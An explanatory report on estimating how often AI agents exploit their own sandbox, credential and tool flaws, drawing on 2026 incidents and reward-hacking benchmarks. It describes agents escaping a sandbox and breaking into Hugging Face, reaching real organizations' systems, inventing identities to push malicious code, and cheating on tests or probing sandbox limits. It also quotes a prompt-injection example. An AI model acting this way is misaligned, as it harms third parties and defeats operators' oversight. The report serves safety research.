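# Estimating how often deployed AI agents exploit their own security flaws

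## What counts as an agent exploiting its own security flaws

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and choosing its next step as it goes. People give agents jobs such as writing code, searching the web and filing expenses. The software around an agent has security flaws, and people have usually worried that attackers would use them against the agent's owner. In 2026 several organizations disclosed that agents had exploited such flaws themselves while working on assigned tasks, though nobody had asked them to. The best-documented cases come from testing and training. How often this happens in ordinary use is an open question, and any answer depends on what one counts.

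### The agent and its surroundings

Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. An agent that files travel receipts might transcribe each photo, submit the expenses, find that the system has flagged a hotel bill, and ask whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again.

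The word "agent" covers both a model and its harness, the software and settings that run it. According to United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), the model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and produces effects outside itself through the harness. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, uses "scaffolding" for much the same layer and treats the model and scaffolding together as the agent system.

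Tools are the services the model can use, such as a command line, a browser or a calendar. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to those services. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. Testing and training usually also involve a grader, which is a program or a second model that decides whether the agent has done the task. A run is one agent working on one task from start to finish, and rates are counted per run.

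A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what a system's owner did not permit, and exploiting it means using it. Many vulnerabilities have an entry in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows an international standard in defining an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to gain unauthorized access to it or make unauthorized use of it. This definition does not require the attacker to be a person. But as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor and a harmed operator, which leaves no obvious place for an event in which the operator's own agent did the damage.

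An agent's own security flaws are the weaknesses it can reach in its sandbox, tools, credentials, grader or connected services. Many will never have a CVE entry. Examples include a password that grants more access than the job needs and a network rule that somebody forgot to switch on.

### Who started it, what boundary, and what the agent could tell

Agent-initiated exploitation occurs when an agent uses one of its own security flaws without direction from a person or from text a person planted. Whether an event counts depends on who started it, what boundary the agent crossed, and whether the agent had been told, or could tell, that crossing it was forbidden.

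Two large classes of event don't count because someone other than the agent started them. The first is attacks that a user orders, such as telling an agent to break into a system. Cybersecurity tests complicate this because the assigned task is itself an attack, so there the criterion is whether the agent kept to the target it was given. The second is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching a user's inbox, where one email tells it to disregard its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

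Prompt injection gets most of the attention in agent security. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that people in the field widely consider indirect prompt injection, which reaches the agent through outside content, the foremost threat to agents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) finds that surveys of agent security mostly catalog attacks against agents and give much less coverage to containing a capable agent. Prompt injection and agent-initiated exploitation should be counted separately, even when the flaw and the damage are identical. The frequency of prompt injection depends on the number of attackers and the quality of their texts, while the frequency of agent-initiated exploitation depends on the model, its tasks and the flaws within its reach. NIST similarly lists attacks such as prompt injection separately from the risk that "uncompromised models" pursue misaligned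 objectives.

Messages between agents are harder to classify. In one of the 2026 incidents, at OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack after finding notes that other agents had left. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, includes an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. For 25 of them, the apparent reasons included an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. No person wrote those assignments, so the runs that followed still meet the definition. But counting those runs as independent events would overstate the evidence.

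An outside observer may be unable to tell whether an agent acted on its own or on a person's orders. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that someone who observes an agent behaving harmfully cannot link it to the account that ran it, whether the cause is an innocent failure or deliberate abuse. For example, a website operator who finds an agent probing a login page cannot tell whether a person told it to.

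The boundary may be a technical control, such as a firewall, or a limit that exists only in the operator's instructions or expectations. Anthropic (2026), replying to NIST's notice in March, gave examples in which no control was broken. An agent without email access sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is permitted to read. US government guidance defines a cybersecurity incident as an act "without lawful authority" that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Anthropic argued that neither part of this definition fits such cases. It also conceded that whether a path was resourceful or unwanted often depends on context that the agent cannot see.

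The definition therefore also depends on whether the agent could tell that its action was not permitted. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which is legitimate when the right person commands it as part of a permitted task and an attack otherwise. Evidence of what the agent could tell comes from its instructions, its surroundings (such as a refused connection) and the reasoning text that many models write before they act. The definition does not depend on the agent's motive. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, drew a similar distinction when he told Scientific American that "rogue" suits the OpenAI incident if the word describes behavior far beyond what the company intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own.

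Accidental damage does not count as exploitation, which requires that the agent used the flaw to help finish its task. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that meet both conditions, and the agent deletes everything that meets either. The agent caused a real loss by misreading the request, without exploiting a weakness. Inconsistency alone does not count either, though researchers at Princeton University, also responding to NIST, add that it can threaten security, since the same agent often produces different outcomes when it repeats a task.

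### A strict reading and a broad one

On the strict reading, a run counts only if the agent crossed a security boundary on its own initiative, defeated a control that was in force, and had been told or could tell that the crossing was forbidden. On the broad reading, a run counts if the agent, undirected, used some weakness in its environment to go beyond what the operator meant to allow. The weakness may be access left open or an overly broad permission, and the agent need not have had any sign that it was out of bounds. Three incidents that came to light in July 2026 show how much the two readings differ.

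An incident at OpenAI counts as agents exploiting their own security flaws on the strict reading. OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models left the sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability in an internal service that supplied software packages, and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had directed them to do this, and they had to get around a working control. METR ran automated classifiers over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that the conduct was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR saw no case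 in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, though the samples are small and METR describes the AI tools it relied on for analysis as often unreliable.

Even so, parts of the incident fall under different headings. The agents exchanged notes through the package service before and during the break-out. In an earlier episode, in May, they did so with credentials that OpenAI had issued to them and, according to OpenAI's technical report, exploited no vulnerability. That use of credentials counts only on the broad reading. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, they exploited someone else's flaws, and that intrusion counts as a consequence of the break-out.

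Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during exercises that asked them to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. The prompt set no limits on where to look, and in their reasoning the models mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. The strict reading excludes this case because the models did not have to defeat any control to reach the internet, and the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access did not prohibit them from using it. The broad reading includes the case.

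Anthropic draws much the same contrast with OpenAI's incident and considers its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it acknowledges that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. This conclusion is convenient for the model's developer, and two objections to it have some force. First, security engineers routinely treat a misconfiguration as a vulnerability and would not excuse a human intruder because a system was left open. Second, in four runs an older model eventually recognized in its reasoning that the target was a real system, but this did not make it stop. The strict count excludes these runs only because no control was in place.

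In the third incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that used this access against real people and organizations. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press for its approval. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. It had not specifically instructed the agents to refrain from such uses of the internet or from deceiving people, and it cannot yet say when, if ever, an agent understood that its actions were real. On the strict reading, the incident does not count, because the agents did not exploit a flaw in their own security. In a broad count it is a borderline case, included only if giving agents more access than the task requires is itself a weakness.

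So the count is one incident on the strict reading and up to three on the broad one. In a large log, the strict count can be zero when the broad count is not. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model got out and broke into real systems, and all six count on the broad reading but none on the strict. Which reading to use depends on the question. An operator who wants to know how often an agent will cause trouble has reason to prefer the broad count, because the break-ins were no less harmful to the organizations affected when the models had been left a way out. Someone who wants to know whether models override restrictions they can recognize needs the strict count.

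A strict count depends on evidence of what the agent could tell, often its reasoning text, so it will be too low wherever nobody kept that text. A broad count depends on knowing what the operator meant to allow, which nobody wrote down in many deployments.

### Reward hacking

Much of the published data is about a related concept, reward hacking, which means getting a task marked as done in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI reports that its agents did this in the July test by looking for ways to obtain the answers, when the test was meant to show whether they could build the attack themselves.

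Reward hacking and an agent's exploitation of its own security flaws overlap, but they are not the same. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. The agent exploited a vulnerability in the setup to get the hidden program and copied it into its answer, which was both reward hacking and exploitation. But the vast majority of the cheating that OpenAI observes consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and most of that involves no security flaw. Some exploits also bring the agent no reward. METR found agents that risked or gave up their own chance of passing to try out techniques for the other agents. The rate of reward hacking is therefore a poor estimate of the rate of exploitation, and will usually be higher. It is also unsettled what counts as reward hacking, since OpenAI notes that in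 many cases people want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

### Where the run takes place

Runs fall into three settings, based on their purpose rather than whose computers they use. In testing and training, a developer or evaluator sets the task and a grader scores the result. In internal use, a developer's staff use agents for real work, sometimes with unreleased models. In public deployment, customers run agents on their own tasks, with their own files and credentials. OpenAI's July incident counts as testing because the runs were tests, even though they took place on the company's internal systems.

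The rate that matters is the share of runs in internal use and public deployment in which an agent exploits one of its own security flaws. Most of the evidence, including the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, comes from testing and training. In those incidents, each organization had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally accompany the released models, to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and had set tasks that called for hacking. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production instructions and harness could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is there.

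## Breaking the rate into factors that can be measured

Nobody can yet count directly how often agents exploit their own security flaws in ordinary use. Such events are probably rare per run, and most may go unnoticed. Researchers can instead estimate the rate by splitting it into factors they can measure separately, then multiplying them.

In the typical case, an agent can reach a flaw while working on a blocked task, meaning one whose permitted route is impossible, broken or much harder than a forbidden one. The agent tries to use the flaw, and the attempt works. The chance per run is then

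p = f × b × a × s

Here f is the share of runs with a reachable flaw, and b is the share of those runs that also have a blocked task. Among runs with both, the attempt rate, a, is the share in which the agent tries to exploit the flaw. The success rate, s, is the share of attempts that work.

The equation is exact for this path as long as each factor is a share of the runs that met the earlier conditions. Measuring a factor in a different population can make the estimate wrong. Suppose 2% of all runs have a blocked task. A carelessly built environment is likely to have both more flaws and more broken tasks, so the share might be 10% among runs with a reachable flaw. An estimate that used 2% would then be one-fifth of the correct value.

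Over N runs, the expected number of events is N × p. The number that becomes known is N × p × recall, where recall is the share of real events that a monitor or reporting system catches. The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates:

| Condition | Illustrative value | Runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All runs (N) | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Reachable flaw (f) | 0.01 | 10,000,000 |
| Blocked task (b) | 0.02 | 200,000 |
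| Attempt (a) | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| Success (s) | 0.1 | 200 |
| Event becomes known (recall) | 0.01 | 2 |

The chance per run is one in 5 million, which gives 200 events, of which two become known. The public tally would also be two if only two events occurred and both became known, so the rate can't be determined from the tally without some estimate of recall, the share of events that become known.

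### Carrying uncertainty through

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the estimate tenfold. If the true attempt rate in the example is 0.1 instead of 0.01, there are 2,000 events and 20 become known. An error in recall changes only the number of known events, but anyone who uses that number to estimate the real total will be off by the same factor.

The simplest way to handle ranges is to multiply all the low ends together and then all the high ends. If each of the four factors could be off by about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) in either direction, the expected number of events runs from 2 to 20,000. The range is so wide because it allows for all four errors being in the same direction.

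If the errors are independent, it is more realistic to add the factors' logarithms and combine their spreads as the square root of the sum of their squares. The same uncertainties then give a range of 20 to 2,000. But the errors may well share a cause. For example, a loose definition of "flaw" distorts several factors at once, and in that case the wider range is safer.

The least certain factor accounts for most of the uncertainty in the combined estimate. If three factors are known to within a factor of two and the fourth only to within a factor of 100, the combined uncertainty is about 117-fold, so better measurements of the first three would barely help. The average is also higher than the middle estimate. If 20 to 2,000 is a 90% range and the spread is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the middle value is 200 but the average is about 530, because the high values raise the average more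 than the low values lower it.

### Attempts on tasks that are not blocked

The model leaves out agents that exploit a flaw although the permitted route was open. They might do so because the flaw offers a shortcut, or because they misjudged what the task required. A fuller version is

p = f × [b × a × s + (1 − b) × a₀ × s₀]

where a₀ and s₀ are the attempt and success rates on tasks that are not blocked.

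The extra term can matter even if a₀ is small, because most tasks are not blocked. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models in simulated work environments with and without added hazards. On average, agents made changes that crossed a boundary in 24.5% of runs with a boundary hazard and in 0.5% of ordinary runs. A boundary hazard is not quite the same as a blocked task, and a change that crosses a boundary need not exploit a security flaw. Still, if hazards were present in 2% of runs, the hazardous and ordinary runs would each contribute about 0.49 percentage points to the overall rate, so a test that used only hazardous environments would miss half of the events.

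The model also treats each run as one attempt. An agent that makes ten attempts per run, each with an independent 10% chance of success, succeeds at least once in about 65% of runs, so a per-attempt success rate is too low for runs with many attempts.

### From one run to a fleet

An operator may also want to know the chance that an exploit happens at all. If runs are independent, the chance that none of N runs has an event is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one is

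1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), so the result depends on the expected number of events, N × p. At the example's rate of one in 5 million, the chance of at least one event is 18% for a million runs, 63% for 5 million, 95% for 15 million and practically 100% for a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could produce many failures.

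Knowing that the event has happened at least once is weak evidence about its rate. Over a billion independent runs, the chance of at least one event is above 95% if the probability per run, p, is greater than three in a billion.

Some runs are riskier than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version of the formula in which each query has its own probability, pᵢ: 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying over all queries. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the unwanted behavior. Developers typically test on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so the most dangerous queries may turn up only after release.

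Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce the behavior, even when a single answer looked safe. They then fitted a trend to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to be useful for something so rare, but the method works only if the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such a forecast may be inaccurate when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the tests lack. A sandbox with an unusual misconfiguration could be such an input.

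### Why events come in bursts

The fleet formula requires independent runs, and copies of one model that share a flaw are not independent. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in the OpenAI incident, the agents' only permitted route to the network was the service that supplied software packages. The flaws in that service were therefore available to many agents at once.

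The wider market has the same structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same inputs.

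Using different models may help less than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs showed substantial common-mode failure, which means they tended to fail in the same places. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which covers the problem from an insurer's perspective, gives a somewhat more hopeful view of failures within a single provider, because providers maintain several model families with different weaknesses.

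Clustering doesn't change the expected number of exploiting runs, but it concentrates them in fewer events. If the example's 200 runs come in bursts of 100, each with a single cause, the expected number of events is two instead of 200, and the chance of at least one falls from near certainty to 86%. With bursts of 1,000, the chance is only 18%. If a billion runs were a year's use, most years would then have no exploiting runs, and a few would have at least 1,000.

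Records should therefore count distinct events and affected runs separately. N × p is the number of exploiting runs, which equals the number of events only when each of those runs has its own cause. Recall also differs between the two counts, because a monitor with an independent 1% chance of catching each exploiting run has a 63% chance of catching at least one in a burst of 100. Large bursts will therefore be overrepresented among known events.

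### What a small count can support

The usual way to express the sampling error in a count is the exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. If a test finds x events in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. Two events in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 0.2% and an interval from about 0.02% to 0.72%, so the upper end is about 30 times the lower end.

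If there are no events, the lower end of the interval is zero and only the upper limit is informative. The chance of no events in n runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate per run. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. So 300 runs with no events support a rate below 1%, and it would take 15 million to support a rate below the example's one in 5 million. The upper end of the two-sided exact 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

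Drug safety has long faced the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For agents, thoroughness is the monitor's recall, the share of events it catches. If a monitor catches 1% of events, a million runs without an alert provide only as much evidence as 10,000 fully observed runs, and the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using rates of voluntary reports to estimate how common side effects are and favors the rule of three. This can make a side effect that nobody saw in trials look more common than it is, because the rule gives an upper limit,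 not a best guess.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the runs are clustered in a few sandboxes. Ten thousand clean runs in one sandbox are a large sample of the model's behavior there, but they provide only one data point for estimating how often sandboxes have flaws.

Splitting a rate into factors can establish a low upper limit with far fewer runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an earlier evaluation in which AI models had failed all ten runs at each of four steps of a dangerous task. If the probabilities multiply, these 40 failures put the chance of completing all four steps in one trial below about 6 in 100,000, at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures at the whole task would only put it below 8.8%.

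That improvement of more than a thousandfold depends on the steps sharing no hidden cause. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which every attempt succeeds if some hidden condition holds and fails otherwise. If the condition holds with probability r, each step tested separately succeeds at rate r. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives r², but the true chance of completing both is r. When r is 1%, the product is a hundred times too low. For an agent's own flaws, the hidden condition might be a particular software version that both breaks the task and introduces the flaw.

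They also show that what the same 40 failures imply about repeated use depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. The agent can make at least 169 attempts at individual steps while its risk of completing the task stays below 1% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Agents that leave notes for later agents, as OpenAI's did, are closer to the second case.

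### How many runs there are

Public data on N are mostly counts of users. Codex, an OpenAI agent first built for programming, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June 2026, according to the company's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In mid-July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, together passed 8 million, the Chinese journalist 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

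Converting users into runs requires assuming how often each user runs an agent. Eight million users would produce about 420 million runs a year at one run per user per week, and about 4.2 billion at ten. The illustrative figure of one billion is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for one company's products, but probably too low for all agents together.

The number of runs per user varies widely. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage for OpenAI, found that in the week before June 11, about two-thirds of users outside the company never had two agents working at once, while nearly 29% of users inside it had five or more at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only with several agents running in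 parallel. An average based on typical customers would miss much of the activity.

N is also growing quickly, and users are giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. They also found that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more had risen from 2.1% to 25.6% since December 2025. Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to encounter a flaw or a blocked step, so f and b per run may rise even if the surrounding software stays the same.

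The estimate also depends on what counts as a run. Johnston and colleagues often count turns. A turn is a user's request and the work that follows it, and one task can take several turns. Only 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool. If N includes all turns, the values of f, b and a must also apply to all turns, including the many in which the agent had little opportunity to exploit anything.

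### How often a flaw is within reach

Security testers usually find flaws in the agent products they examine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's 2025 tests of two proprietary products, both of which had serious weaknesses, including poor isolation and ways to run unauthorized commands. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four popular open-source agents and found that several protections failed in practice. One of the four, OpenClaw, accumulated more than 100 entries in the public vulnerability catalog within about six months of its release. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents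 offered as targets.

These samples are very small and far from random. Finding flaws in two out of two products gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the share of products with flaws, before accounting for how the testers chose them.

Larger surveys cover the components that agents use. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers that offer tools to agents over the internet and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some servers may have had several, so at most one in six had any. Padilla also found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. This is a serious weakness against outsiders but matters less here, because an agent connected to a server usually already has permission to use it.

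Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent's abilities, and flagged 26.1% as having at least one vulnerability. In a validation sample, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold across the whole collection, the two errors nearly cancel and the corrected share is about 27%. But the paper's definition of a vulnerability includes deliberately malicious code, which belongs with attacks on agents, and poor practices that may never give an agent access it should not have.

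The evidence closest to an agent's own flaws concerns denylists, lists of commands that an agent must not run. Rashidi reports that in automated tests of 1,709 denylists from public code, between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. These lists are meant to restrain the agent itself, but a fragile list matters only in runs where it is the main barrier and the agent has something to gain by getting past it.

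None of these percentages is a direct estimate of f, because they are shares of products, servers, skills or lists, not of runs. One flawed server may handle a million runs while a hundred others handle none. Operators may have patched a flaw or switched off the feature that contains it. Testers also look for weaknesses deliberately, sometimes with access to the source code, whereas an agent comes across them while doing other work.

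f also depends on whether hard-to-find flaws count. If any undiscovered weakness counts, f is probably close to 100%, since complex software nearly always has some. If only flaws that an agent could plausibly notice and use during a task count, f could be 1% or less. Either definition can work, but the attempt and success rates must refer to the same kind of flaw. Replacing the example's 1% with the 26% from the skills survey would raise the result from 200 events to 5,200, but that would be a mistake if the attempt and success rates came from tests that placed an obvious flaw in the agent's path.

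## How often agents cheat when a task has a loophole

A security flaw that an agent can reach matters only if the agent tries to use it. Nobody has published figures on how often agents try this in ordinary use. The closest large body of data comes from tests of reward hacking. In these tests, researchers give an agent a task that has a known loophole or no honest solution, run the task many times, and count the runs in which the agent cheats.

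In tests published in 2026, agents cheated between 0% and 91% of the time when a task had a loophole. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it depends on how the researchers built the tasks, what they told the agents, and whether they counted attempts or only successes.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one case, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test expected 3. The instructions told agents to follow the specification when it conflicted with the tests and not to modify the tests. An agent that passed must therefore have cheated, so the researchers could identify cheating without judging the agent's intentions.

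These results are dated, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects when one test had a wrong expected value, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained puzzles with one wrong expected value, it cheated on 2.9%.

Small changes in the setup had large effects. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and in 1% when told to stop and report a faulty test. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the same change lowered the rate from above 85% to 33%. On the large projects, the stricter instructions had less effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. But when Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate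 changed much less. A deployed agent can often ask its user for help, so a test without that option probably overstates how often the agent would cheat.

This design also counts only successful cheating, so it measures a × s in the equation for p, the attempt rate times the success rate. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to almost nothing, but the agents may have kept trying.

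METR reported in 2025 that o3 and other models cheated on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, in some cases by interfering with how the scoring program measured time. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, an independent rerun of one of these tasks, found that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs (exact 95% interval 69% to 100%). Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10 (7% to 65%). Results from a single task are weak evidence about the rest of the set.

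### Shortcuts that agents could ignore

An agent may also cheat on a task it could do honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build models that predict one column of an artificial data table from the others, aiming for the best possible score on a public test set. In two of the three kinds of task, an honest model could learn a real pattern, but an agent could score higher by exploiting overlap between the training data and the public test, for example by looking up the known values for a particular device instead of predicting them. In the third kind, the labels were coin flips, so no honest model could do better than chance. A hidden test set without the overlap showed whether an improvement was genuine.

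Across seven agents, 57.1% of the judged runs involved reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the runs where it did log some, the rate was 46.8%. The AI judges were reasonably consistent, and a third judge from an unrelated model family put the overall rate at 59.5%. For six of the seven agents, the transcripts showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges considered cheating.

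The coin-flip task had the lowest rate, at 16.3%, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% for the other two. The counting rule explains at least part of this low rate, which seems to contradict the idea that blocked tasks provoke cheating. Agents often read the answers to the public test and used them to choose between candidate models, although the instructions forbade using those answers except through the scoring program. Prasad and colleagues told their judges not to count this unless the leak carried through to the submitted solution. A count of how often agents ignored the prohibition would have included more of these runs.

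### Loopholes that were already closed

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the loophole and checked whether agents looked for it anyway. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, and each required the agent to work out a change that the project's developers had since made. A carelessly prepared copy of the project may still contain that change in its version history. Gui deleted the history, cut off network access and ran each model three times per task.

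Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families were tested, and at least one searched for a leaked answer on 18 of the 20 tasks. The agents usually started honestly and began searching when they got stuck. They tried the version history first, then other parts of the file system, and sometimes tested the limits of the sandbox. The two tasks on which no model searched for a leaked answer were among the easiest by Gui's measure.

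Gui does not report the share of runs that included a search. The published tables mark a task if any of a model's three runs included one, which makes searches look more frequent than they are per run. If each run had an independent 30% chance of including a search, about two-thirds of tasks would be marked. The models still differ widely. On the last ten tasks, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has a mark on nine and Kimi-K2.7-Code on one.

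Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline. It was flagged on one of 20 tasks, and Gui considers what it did there ordinary engineering. If it cheated in none of its 60 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on its cheating rate, or somewhat more because repeated runs of one task are not independent. Gui concludes that Anthropic has fixed the cheating that people reported in earlier Claude models. Twenty coding tasks are limited evidence for that conclusion, given the 76.1% rate for Opus 4.6 on a different kind of problem.

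*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Nvidia, gives rates per run and separates attempts from successes. The researchers cleared the version histories, then ran three open models three times on each of 413 programming tasks from two benchmarks. The standard instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking for an existing solution. A panel of three AI judges read every transcript. All figures below are percentages of runs.

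| Benchmark and model | Attempts, network open | Successes, network open | Attempts, network closed | Successes, network closed | Attempts when told to work independently, network open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7 | 43.8 | 58.7 | 25.2 | 14.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: GLM-5.3 Flash | 84.7 | 71.2 | 83.3 | 23.9 | 9.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90.1 | 79.2 | 91.0 | 34.0 | 13.8 |
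| DeepSWE: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.1 | 17.4 | 86.7 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSWE: GLM-5.3 Flash | 55.5 | 6.2 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSWE: Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 74.6 | 7.4 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Closing the network barely changed how often agents tried to cheat. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen attempted a shortcut in about 90% of runs with the network open or closed, but closing it cut the success rate in those runs from 88% to 37%. On DeepSWE, the success rate fell to zero. A developer who looked only at successes would conclude that the sandbox had solved the problem, but the same model would go back to cheating in a less secure environment.

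However, the attempt figures include behavior that has nothing to do with security. Ludwig and colleagues also count it as an exploit when an agent writes out a solution it remembers from training, while Gui treats that as honest work.

The lowest published rates come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested mostly older models on tasks with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, GPT-4o used one in 0.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate at 13.9%.

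### What a prohibition changes

Ludwig and colleagues added an instruction that told agents to build the solution independently and named the sources that were off limits. Attempts to cheat fell by a factor of 4 to 63, depending on the model, benchmark and network setting, to between 0.9% and 14.2% of runs. These low rates are less certain than the high ones. In a check on Qwen's runs, people and the AI judges disagreed on 11% to 23% of the runs with the added instruction, which is about as large as the attempt rate.

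In BaitBench, a rule against the shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often with the rule.

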